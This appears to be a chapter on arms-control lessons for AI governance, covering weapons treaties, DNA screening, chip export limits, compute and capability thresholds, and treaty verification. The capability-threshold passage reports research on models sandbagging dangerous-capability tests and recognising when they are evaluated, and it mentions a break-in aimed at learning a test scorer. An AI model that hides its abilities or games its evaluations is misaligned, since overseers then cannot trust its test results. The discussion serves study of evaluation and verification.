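Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits microbes, other biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no preventive, protective or other peaceful justification. It also prohibits weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Because the 1972 wording doesn't list specific agents, it covers organisms that nobody could have made then and needs no amendment each time biology advances.

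Ricin is a chemical made by a living thing, so it falls under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists it as one of two toxins in Schedule 1, which means a state that makes it must meet set limits and reporting duties. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the only test is whether the type and quantity have a peaceful justification, and there is no agreed figure for how much is justified.

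The uncertainty is greatest in defensive research. In the late 1990s the CIA had a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested to find out how well it would work. American officials regarded the project as defensive, but some government lawyers doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention allowed anyone to build such a device for any reason. In the 1990s talks on an inspection protocol, Russia wanted agreed lists and quantities, but other governments feared that anything left off a list would look permitted. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by stating that its Schedules don't define chemical weapons, and a biological protocol could have done the same.

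### Suppliers' groups

States can also restrict the things a weapon-maker needs. Limits on nuclear material have stayed useful because no advance in computing or manufacturing will change how plutonium fissions. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. Some critics think this figure was always too high, since a skilled designer needs less.

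Equipment is harder to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The group's common control lists aren't legally binding. The first list covered items made specially for nuclear use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its secret programme with ordinary industrial equipment, and the group added a second list for dual-use goods in 1992.

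Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran led to a similar arrangement, the Australia Group, in 1985. Its 42 member countries and the European Union coordinate their licensing of chemical precursors, pathogens and equipment such as large fermenters. If one member refuses a sale, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

These groups can make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but they have little control over producers outside them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts for Libya made at a factory in Malaysia, which wasn't a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The groups also lack legitimacy with many of the countries they affect. Iran and other developing countries have complained that a club of exporters is denying them technology they were promised for peaceful use under the chemical and biological weapons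 conventions. The complaint has some merit, since the suppliers wrote the lists without them.

### Screening orders for DNA

Anyone trying to make a dangerous virus from scratch would need its DNA or RNA, which companies make to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the American rules on this screening from voluntary guidance in 2010 to conditions on federal research funding.

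The White House's 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening relied on a list of regulated pathogens and toxins. A sequence was of concern if it most closely matched part of one of them, unless the identical sequence also occurred in something unregulated, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In October 2026 the standard was due to shift from what a sequence resembles to what it does. Less than two weeks before the change, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance companies needed. An executive order of May 2025 had already required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

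The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, sets out the terms. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Federally funded buyers may get benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside the laboratory) only from certified suppliers, and the machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose eligibility for federal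 funds for up to five years.

The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives other objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that someone could order fragments below the minimum length from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the rules leave out machines already in use and other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change as real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

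Foreign suppliers are another gap. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are Chinese. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American market-access requirements to encourage screening abroad without a treaty. The November policy will probably encourage it only weakly, because a foreign company with no federally funded American customers loses nothing by ignoring the policy. A law covering every sale in the United States would have more effect. NTI wants Congress to pass one, and GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026) also called for mandatory screening.

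Screening software needs constant upkeep as well. In October 2025 researchers reported a gap that could let AI-redesigned proteins through undetected, which the companies had already patched, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A list can last longer if it also covers unlisted items with similar effects, though somebody would still have to judge which effects are similar. A rule on foreign investment that the US Treasury proposed in October 2026 would cover export-controlled agents and also "novel agents and toxins capable of similar effects", according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*.

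### AI chips and the trouble with a published number

American export controls on AI chips use numerical limits, and Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has repeatedly designed products to fit under them. The October 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so the company slowed the chip's connections from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800, with the same processing power.

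In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections. The main limit was now a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 and A800 both score 4,992. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has faster memory than the company's far more powerful H100. The score leaves out memory speed, which matters more for running a model than for training one, so it was a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for running models. That use became much more important soon afterwards, when developers began to have models reason at length before answering.

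Governments can also loosen a limit that still works. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which scores nearly 16,000, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies a rule to any AI model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For most language models, that number is roughly six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

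The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold takes about a month with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks even though it exceeds the threshold, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, regulators use a measurable quantity to decide what to examine, but the legal test is broader.

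Compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and large amounts need large numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer study, but *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

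The main cause of that change is better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25/g^t after t years. With g = 3, the requirement reaches 10^24 when 3^t = 10, so

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

Over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, the factor would be 3^24, or about 3 × 10^11. The same capability would then need about 4 × 10^13 FLOP, which a good graphics card can do in under a second. Efficiency gains will surely run into limits long before then, so these figures are not a prediction.

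Published estimates of g vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in a January 2025 essay that the yearly factor was about four. The table shows what each rate would mean if it continued.

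| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^25 to become 10^24 | Factor over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 4.4 years | 3 × 10^5 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 2 × 10^6 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 7 × 10^10 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.7 years | 3 × 10^14 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 2 × 10^17 |

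Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, the job would take one H100 about a day. A fixed number therefore can't last until mid-century unless that progress nearly stops.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, provides a rough check on the central estimate. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its training, a third of the European threshold. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 did better on most standard tests. The compute needed for this level of performance therefore fell about sixfold in 21 months, or about 2.8 times a year, which is close to the central estimate.

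The drift may be slower for small models. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the improvements made since 2012 and found that most of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If so, the extrapolation to tiny amounts of compute overstates the change. But a count of training compute leaves out other ways to improve a model, such as giving it tools, letting it work longer on each question, or training it on a larger model's answers.

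Spending on training has meanwhile risen, so the threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on the danger they fear. It should rise as the most advanced systems use more computation if the concern is those systems' unknown abilities. If regulators fear a specific ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and it will eventually cover universities and hobbyists. A proposed agreement against superintelligence sets limits below the European one, so it would reach those groups sooner.

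### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold restricts systems based on what they can do, regardless of how they were built. A ban on models that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent would mean the same in 2050 as in 2026, and more efficient algorithms wouldn't weaken it. It would also leave large but harmless models unrestricted. The case for such thresholds is strong in principle, and arms control has used them before.

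The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the treaty's final dispute, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres, and Russia insisted that the missile's maximum range was 480. The United States left the treaty in 2019. The two governments could not agree on a missile's range, which is far easier to define than the ability to help with a weapon.

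Parties to a treaty restricting AI capabilities would first have to agree on how to test for them. Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, and test results are often unclear when a model is near a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company can choose caution in such a case, but a treaty would need a rule for who bears the burden of proof. A government whose leading model was in question would probably want the accuser to bear it.

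A model may also score poorly because the testers didn't try hard enough or because someone wanted it to fail. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models could be trained to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while doing normally on others. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut emissions only while the tests lasted. Models can often recognise a test without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models distinguished tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. The Hugging Face break-in was partly an attempt to learn how a test's scorer worked.

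Publishing a capability test's questions lets developers train on the answers and, for weapons, may reveal dangerous information. But other governments can't check that the test is fair if the questions are secret. A joint panel of cleared experts could hold the questions, if the states involved trusted its members.

The tests also need regular replacement as models learn to solve them and as new tools make old models more capable. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a government that wants to stop dangerous training before it starts still needs a measure such as compute. It could use a low compute threshold to decide which projects must report and undergo tests, then use the results to decide what the developer may do next. A technical body would need the power to revise both the threshold and the tests without asking every member to ratify the change. The Chemical Weapons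 Convention already allows its Schedules to be changed this way, but adding the novichoks still took more than two years.

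## How compliance is checked

Verification means gathering and checking evidence that parties are keeping an agreement. It can slow cheating and raise the chance that others find out in time to respond, but it can't prove that a state is innocent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of it, and many proposals for AI borrow its methods.

### Nuclear safeguards, step by step

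Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must accept them on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

The state first submits a declaration that lists its nuclear material and describes each plant's layout, the flow of material through it and the operator's accounting procedures. It must provide preliminary details of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, according to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. Inspectors compare the finished plant with the design and choose where to take measurements.

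Accounting comes next. The operator records everything that enters and leaves each part of the plant, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect instruments, the gap between the plutonium recorded and the plutonium measured would be zero unless somebody had removed some. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the planned output of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors tolerate a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, they should react only when more than about 132 kilograms (1.645 × 80) seems to be missing. A diversion of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time.

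Inspectors therefore measure more often than once a year at such plants. They also seal containers and equipment and install cameras, so they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. An older edition of the IAEA glossary, from 2001, treats accounting as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as complementary. At a very large plant, the seals and cameras may well matter more.

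Inspectors check the operator's records against the state's reports, count and measure items, take samples and examine the seals. In 2024 the agency's staff made over 3,000 such inspections, spread across more than 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could use diverted material. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material with which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is how long it would take to turn that material into finished metal parts if everything else were ready. The detection goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition.

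| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detect diversion within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

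These goals applied to states where the IAEA had not concluded that everything was declared. The IAEA now designs a plan for each state, so the goals are better read as benchmarks than as current rules. The one-month goal for metal was always loose because it is longer than the conversion time.

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had secretly pursued a bomb while passing the inspections required by its safeguards agreement. The IAEA then looked for ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on, for example, uranium mines, fuel research and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and take samples from surfaces, soil or water.

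At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA. An EU statement of June 2026 said the IAEA had concluded that 75 states kept all their nuclear material in peaceful activities, and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements. Fifteen states still used an old exemption for countries with very little nuclear material. The IAEA draws no conclusions about them, because its board decided in 2005 that the exemption was a weakness in the system.

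Inspectors who lose access can't check what a country has declared, as happened in Iran. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States later joined in. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in that campaign, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

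Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aimed to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but its inspectors had been shut out for seventeen. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA's board, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Inspectors can report that they have been denied access, but governments decide whether to impose a penalty.

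### What a sample of sites can reveal

No inspectorate can be everywhere, so it has to choose. Suppose that a state declares 100 sites, that 5 of them are violating an agreement, and that inspectors visit 20 at random and recognise any violation they see. They miss the first violating site if it is among the 80 they don't visit, a chance of 80/100. Given that, the chance of missing the second is 79/99, and so on:

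chance of catching at least one = 1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 68 per cent.

If only one site is violating, the chance of detecting it is 20 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, inspectors would have to visit 37 sites in the first case and 90 in the second. A state that cheats at only one site is therefore much harder to catch this way, although inspectors can improve these odds by visiting the most suspicious sites more often.

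A 20 per cent chance may sound useless, but the inspectors come back. After five years of fresh random draws, they would have caught the single violator with a probability of about 67 per cent. The effect on a government's incentives follows from the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where a year of successful cheating was worth 5, joint restraint 3 and joint racing 1. If each year's inspections catch a cheat with probability q, and both states race from then on, restraint is at least as good as cheating when

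δ ≥ 1/(1 + q),

where δ is again the discount factor. Certain detection gives the earlier figure of 0.5. With q at 68 per cent, the minimum is about 0.60, and with q at 20 per cent it is about 0.83. A fairly patient government might therefore be deterred by quite modest inspections, provided the others really would respond.

This calculation does not cover undeclared sites. Inspectors draw their 20 sites from the state's own list of 100, so they would miss a secret 101st site even if they visited every site on the list. Finding it takes other evidence, such as satellite photographs, trade records, traces in the environment, intelligence or an informant. In 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not yet declared. Nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of secret sites these methods find, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

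### Routine and challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and many of their civilian chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the declared sites.

The routine system has worked best at overseeing destruction. States declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and 97 production facilities. According to India's NACWC, inspectors verified the destruction of 74 of those facilities and the conversion of the other 23 to peaceful purposes, and made 2,053 inspections at sites where states were destroying weapons. Chemistry World reported that the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

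Checks on industry are much more limited. The OPCW used to plan 241 industrial inspections a year, but planned 200 in both 2024 and 2025. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so 200 inspections cover about 4 per cent of them a year, although inspectors visit the riskier ones more often.

Syria's case showed how much the system depends on what states declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW supervised the destruction of the weapons it declared. Inspectors later identified 26 problems with the declaration, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The problems involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme.

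Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in, but the work was still difficult. Specialists from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW advised the new authorities to leave them there. The inspectors knew the location for five months before they visited, because they lacked the information and security guarantees they needed to go sooner. When they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed in December 2025 and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them.

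Under the convention, any party that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on the other's territory, at declared or undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

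In principle this closes the gap left by routine inspection, but no state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A state that makes an accusation may have to reveal its sources. The accused state can respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser, and can claim vindication if inspectors find nothing. Supporters say the possibility of a challenge inspection deters cheating, but the lack of requests neither confirms nor refutes this. The OPCW can't start one itself. Its Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

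The IAEA has a comparable power, the special inspection, and has hardly used it either. When it asked for one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The missing inspectorate for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance. From 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their defensive programmes and certain laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have visited some of the declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch a determined cheat but would expose defensive work and commercial secrets. That December the parties suspended their review conference without agreeing on what to do next.

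The first American objection had some merit. Biology has no good equivalent of the significant quantity, because microbes multiply and a small sample can become a large stock within days. Vaccine plants and weapons plants also use much of the same equipment. But inspectors can sometimes succeed, as they did in Iraq. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and that Iraq couldn't explain where it had gone. When confronted, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents, and it revealed more after a senior official defected the following month. The inspectors had in effect done material accounting, tracking bacterial nutrient instead of uranium. They also had powers that the Security Council had imposed after a war, and no state would accept such powers in a voluntary treaty.

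The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are left with a yearly exchange of information, which many of them don't take part in. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose topics included verification. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the next review conference, due by 2027. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on less contentious bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. In late 2026 the convention still had no inspectorate.

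### When inspection helps an attacker

The United States argued against the biological protocol partly on the grounds that it would put secrets at risk. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers a general theory of this kind of problem. Two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power at a lower level of arms, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that the state becomes easier to attack.

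The argument is that no agreement is possible if reassuring the rival takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow, even when both governments would honour the agreement. To be sure that a country has only 50 mobile missiles, for instance, its rival may need to know where they are, and that knowledge would also help the rival destroy them.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein feared, with reason, for his own security. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and American and British aircraft bombed those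 services, among other targets, in December 1998. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union long rejected inspections on its territory as spying. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that each side could count by satellite.

More recent events also suggest that attacks make governments less willing to accept inspections. When President Putin suspended Russia's part in the last nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. Iran, whose declared nuclear sites had been bombed, told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards "would be inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" (IAEA, 2026). A government in that position may well hesitate to reveal the location of another site.

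But a state that was cheating would give the same excuse. The Soviet Union had a vast illegal biological weapons programme to hide, so its resistance to inspections isn't good evidence that it feared attack. Outsiders can usually tell the two motives apart only afterwards, as they did in Iraq once the invading forces had found no stockpiles.

Another reply is that a state's tolerance for inspection can change. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Soviet missiles were no less vulnerable than they had been a few years earlier, but Mikhail Gorbachev was less afraid that the United States would attack. Coe and Vaynman could answer that lower fear should help make agreement possible. Still, the case suggests that political change can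 make a state more willing to accept inspection even when technology hasn't made inspection safer.

Managed access also loosens it, and some technologies are easier to monitor safely than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is used throughout much of the economy or the armed forces. Both are true of AI. The theory probably explains many failures, but Coe and Vaynman's three cases don't show that it is the main explanation for most of them.

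### Checks on AI development

An agreement on AI could limit how large a model anyone trains, or require tests before a developer goes further. Checking compliance with either rule would require finding the relevant computers and learning what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China might check on each other. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has called for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

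*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is easier than searching for secret data centres because few companies can make advanced chips. The plan includes a global registry of chips, a record of each change of hands and identity checks on buyers. The paper acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that need modified hardware. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

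Inspectors could then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately, since it requires access more than new technology. As with uranium, the count is only as accurate as the starting inventory, and many thousands of chips are already in use around the world.

Finding the chips doesn't show what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a log of its work and let a verifier re-run part of it on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder couldn't support a prohibited training run. Nuclear inspectors account for material in the same way, and both methods are weaker at large sites, where a smaller unexplained share could hide a violation. At a site with 10,000 H100 chips,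 a month-long run that reached the European Union's threshold would use around 8 per cent of the year's chip-hours, so inspectors must account for at least 92 per cent of them. At a site with 100,000 such chips, they must account for over 99 per cent.

Other methods are meant to recognise training from outside, by its power use or network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who doesn't cooperate. Even with cooperation, that accuracy would produce many false alarms if training runs were a small share of jobs. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Such software could help inspectors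 decide where to look, but its results alone couldn't support an accusation.

A simpler idea is to restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site.

On-chip mechanisms would build the check into the hardware. A chip could report its rough location, count the operations it performs, or stop at a limit unless it had a valid licence. The counting circuits could be small. One proposal would add 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or about half of 1 per cent of the transistors on an H100. The hard part is making the mechanisms trustworthy in a rival government's building. Ansari argues that they needn't be tamper-proof as long as inspectors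 can detect tampering, as the IAEA does with its seals.

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms, using published work rather than new tests, and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. For on-chip counting, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If chip-makers had started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a secure processor added to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years. Their estimate leaves out the time needed to fit the device to chips around the world, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Ansari also cites reviewers who found no working prototype of any on-chip mechanism.

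| Check | State of readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by developers and cloud companies | In use or deployable now | Governments mostly rely on the companies' own figures |
| Chip registry | Needs rules and cooperation more than research | Chips sold before it began |
| Data-centre inspection | Could start now, given access | Exposes sites and commercial secrets |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Works with cooperative operators | Untested against deception |
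| Re-running logged work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Must cover nearly all chip-hours at large sites |
| On-chip counting | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | No working prototype; tampering |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start now | Depends on protection from reprisals |

Reporting is the only method of checking compliance that governments already require at any scale, and it is weak on its own. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking the training compute figures that companies report.

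People may be the best source of evidence about compliance in the near term. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help check many kinds of claim, including claims about research methods that no camera could record. Training a leading model takes many skilled employees, and a government hiding the work would have to keep all of them quiet. Interviews with specialists brought the Syrian cylinders to light, but those specialists spoke after their government had fallen. An engineer in a secret state project would take a far greater risk. A treaty could promise protection or asylum, though extending that to relatives at home would be hard.

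Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here because an inspector at a data centre might learn how to steal a model or where to strike. Theft is probably the greater worry, since large data centres are already visible from space. The on-chip methods would reduce that risk by revealing only what the treaty requires, but they are years away. The methods available now are intrusive, and so far companies have controlled the access, as OpenAI did during METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Before the early 2030s, a treaty between the United States and China would have to rely mainly on foreign inspectors inside each country's most valuable laboratories. Neither government is likely to allow that unless it fears the other's hidden work more than it fears the inspectors.

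## What makes states join, comply and stay

Inspectors can report a violation, but the report matters only if the violating government has something to lose. Treaties and their backers offer technology, money and protection, and they threaten violators with lost trade, sanctions and sometimes bombing. These offers and threats have worked mostly on states that needed something from the governments making them.

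### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline, so the states without weapons had to meet their obligations at once and wait for the nuclear powers to disarm.

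President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though it is hard to say how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves. Its offer of civilian nuclear technology may even have encouraged some states to seek weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a military threat. Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports that some Iranian members of parliament want to leave the treaty, partly because they say Iran never got the civilian technology it was due.

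Promises of protection have probably done more than technical obstacles to keep states from building nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could both have built a bomb, but the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons work in the 1970s, and each stopped under American pressure because neither could easily replace American support.

Ukraine received much weaker assurances when it gave up its nuclear weapons. It had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but none promised to fight for Ukraine. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine might not have managed to keep usable weapons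 anyway, but any government considering a similar deal now has good reason to ask for a defence treaty instead of a pledge.

### How the ozone treaty made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had refused to join without such help. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

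Members also had to restrict trade with non-members. They stopped buying the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling the chemicals to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products from non-members that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

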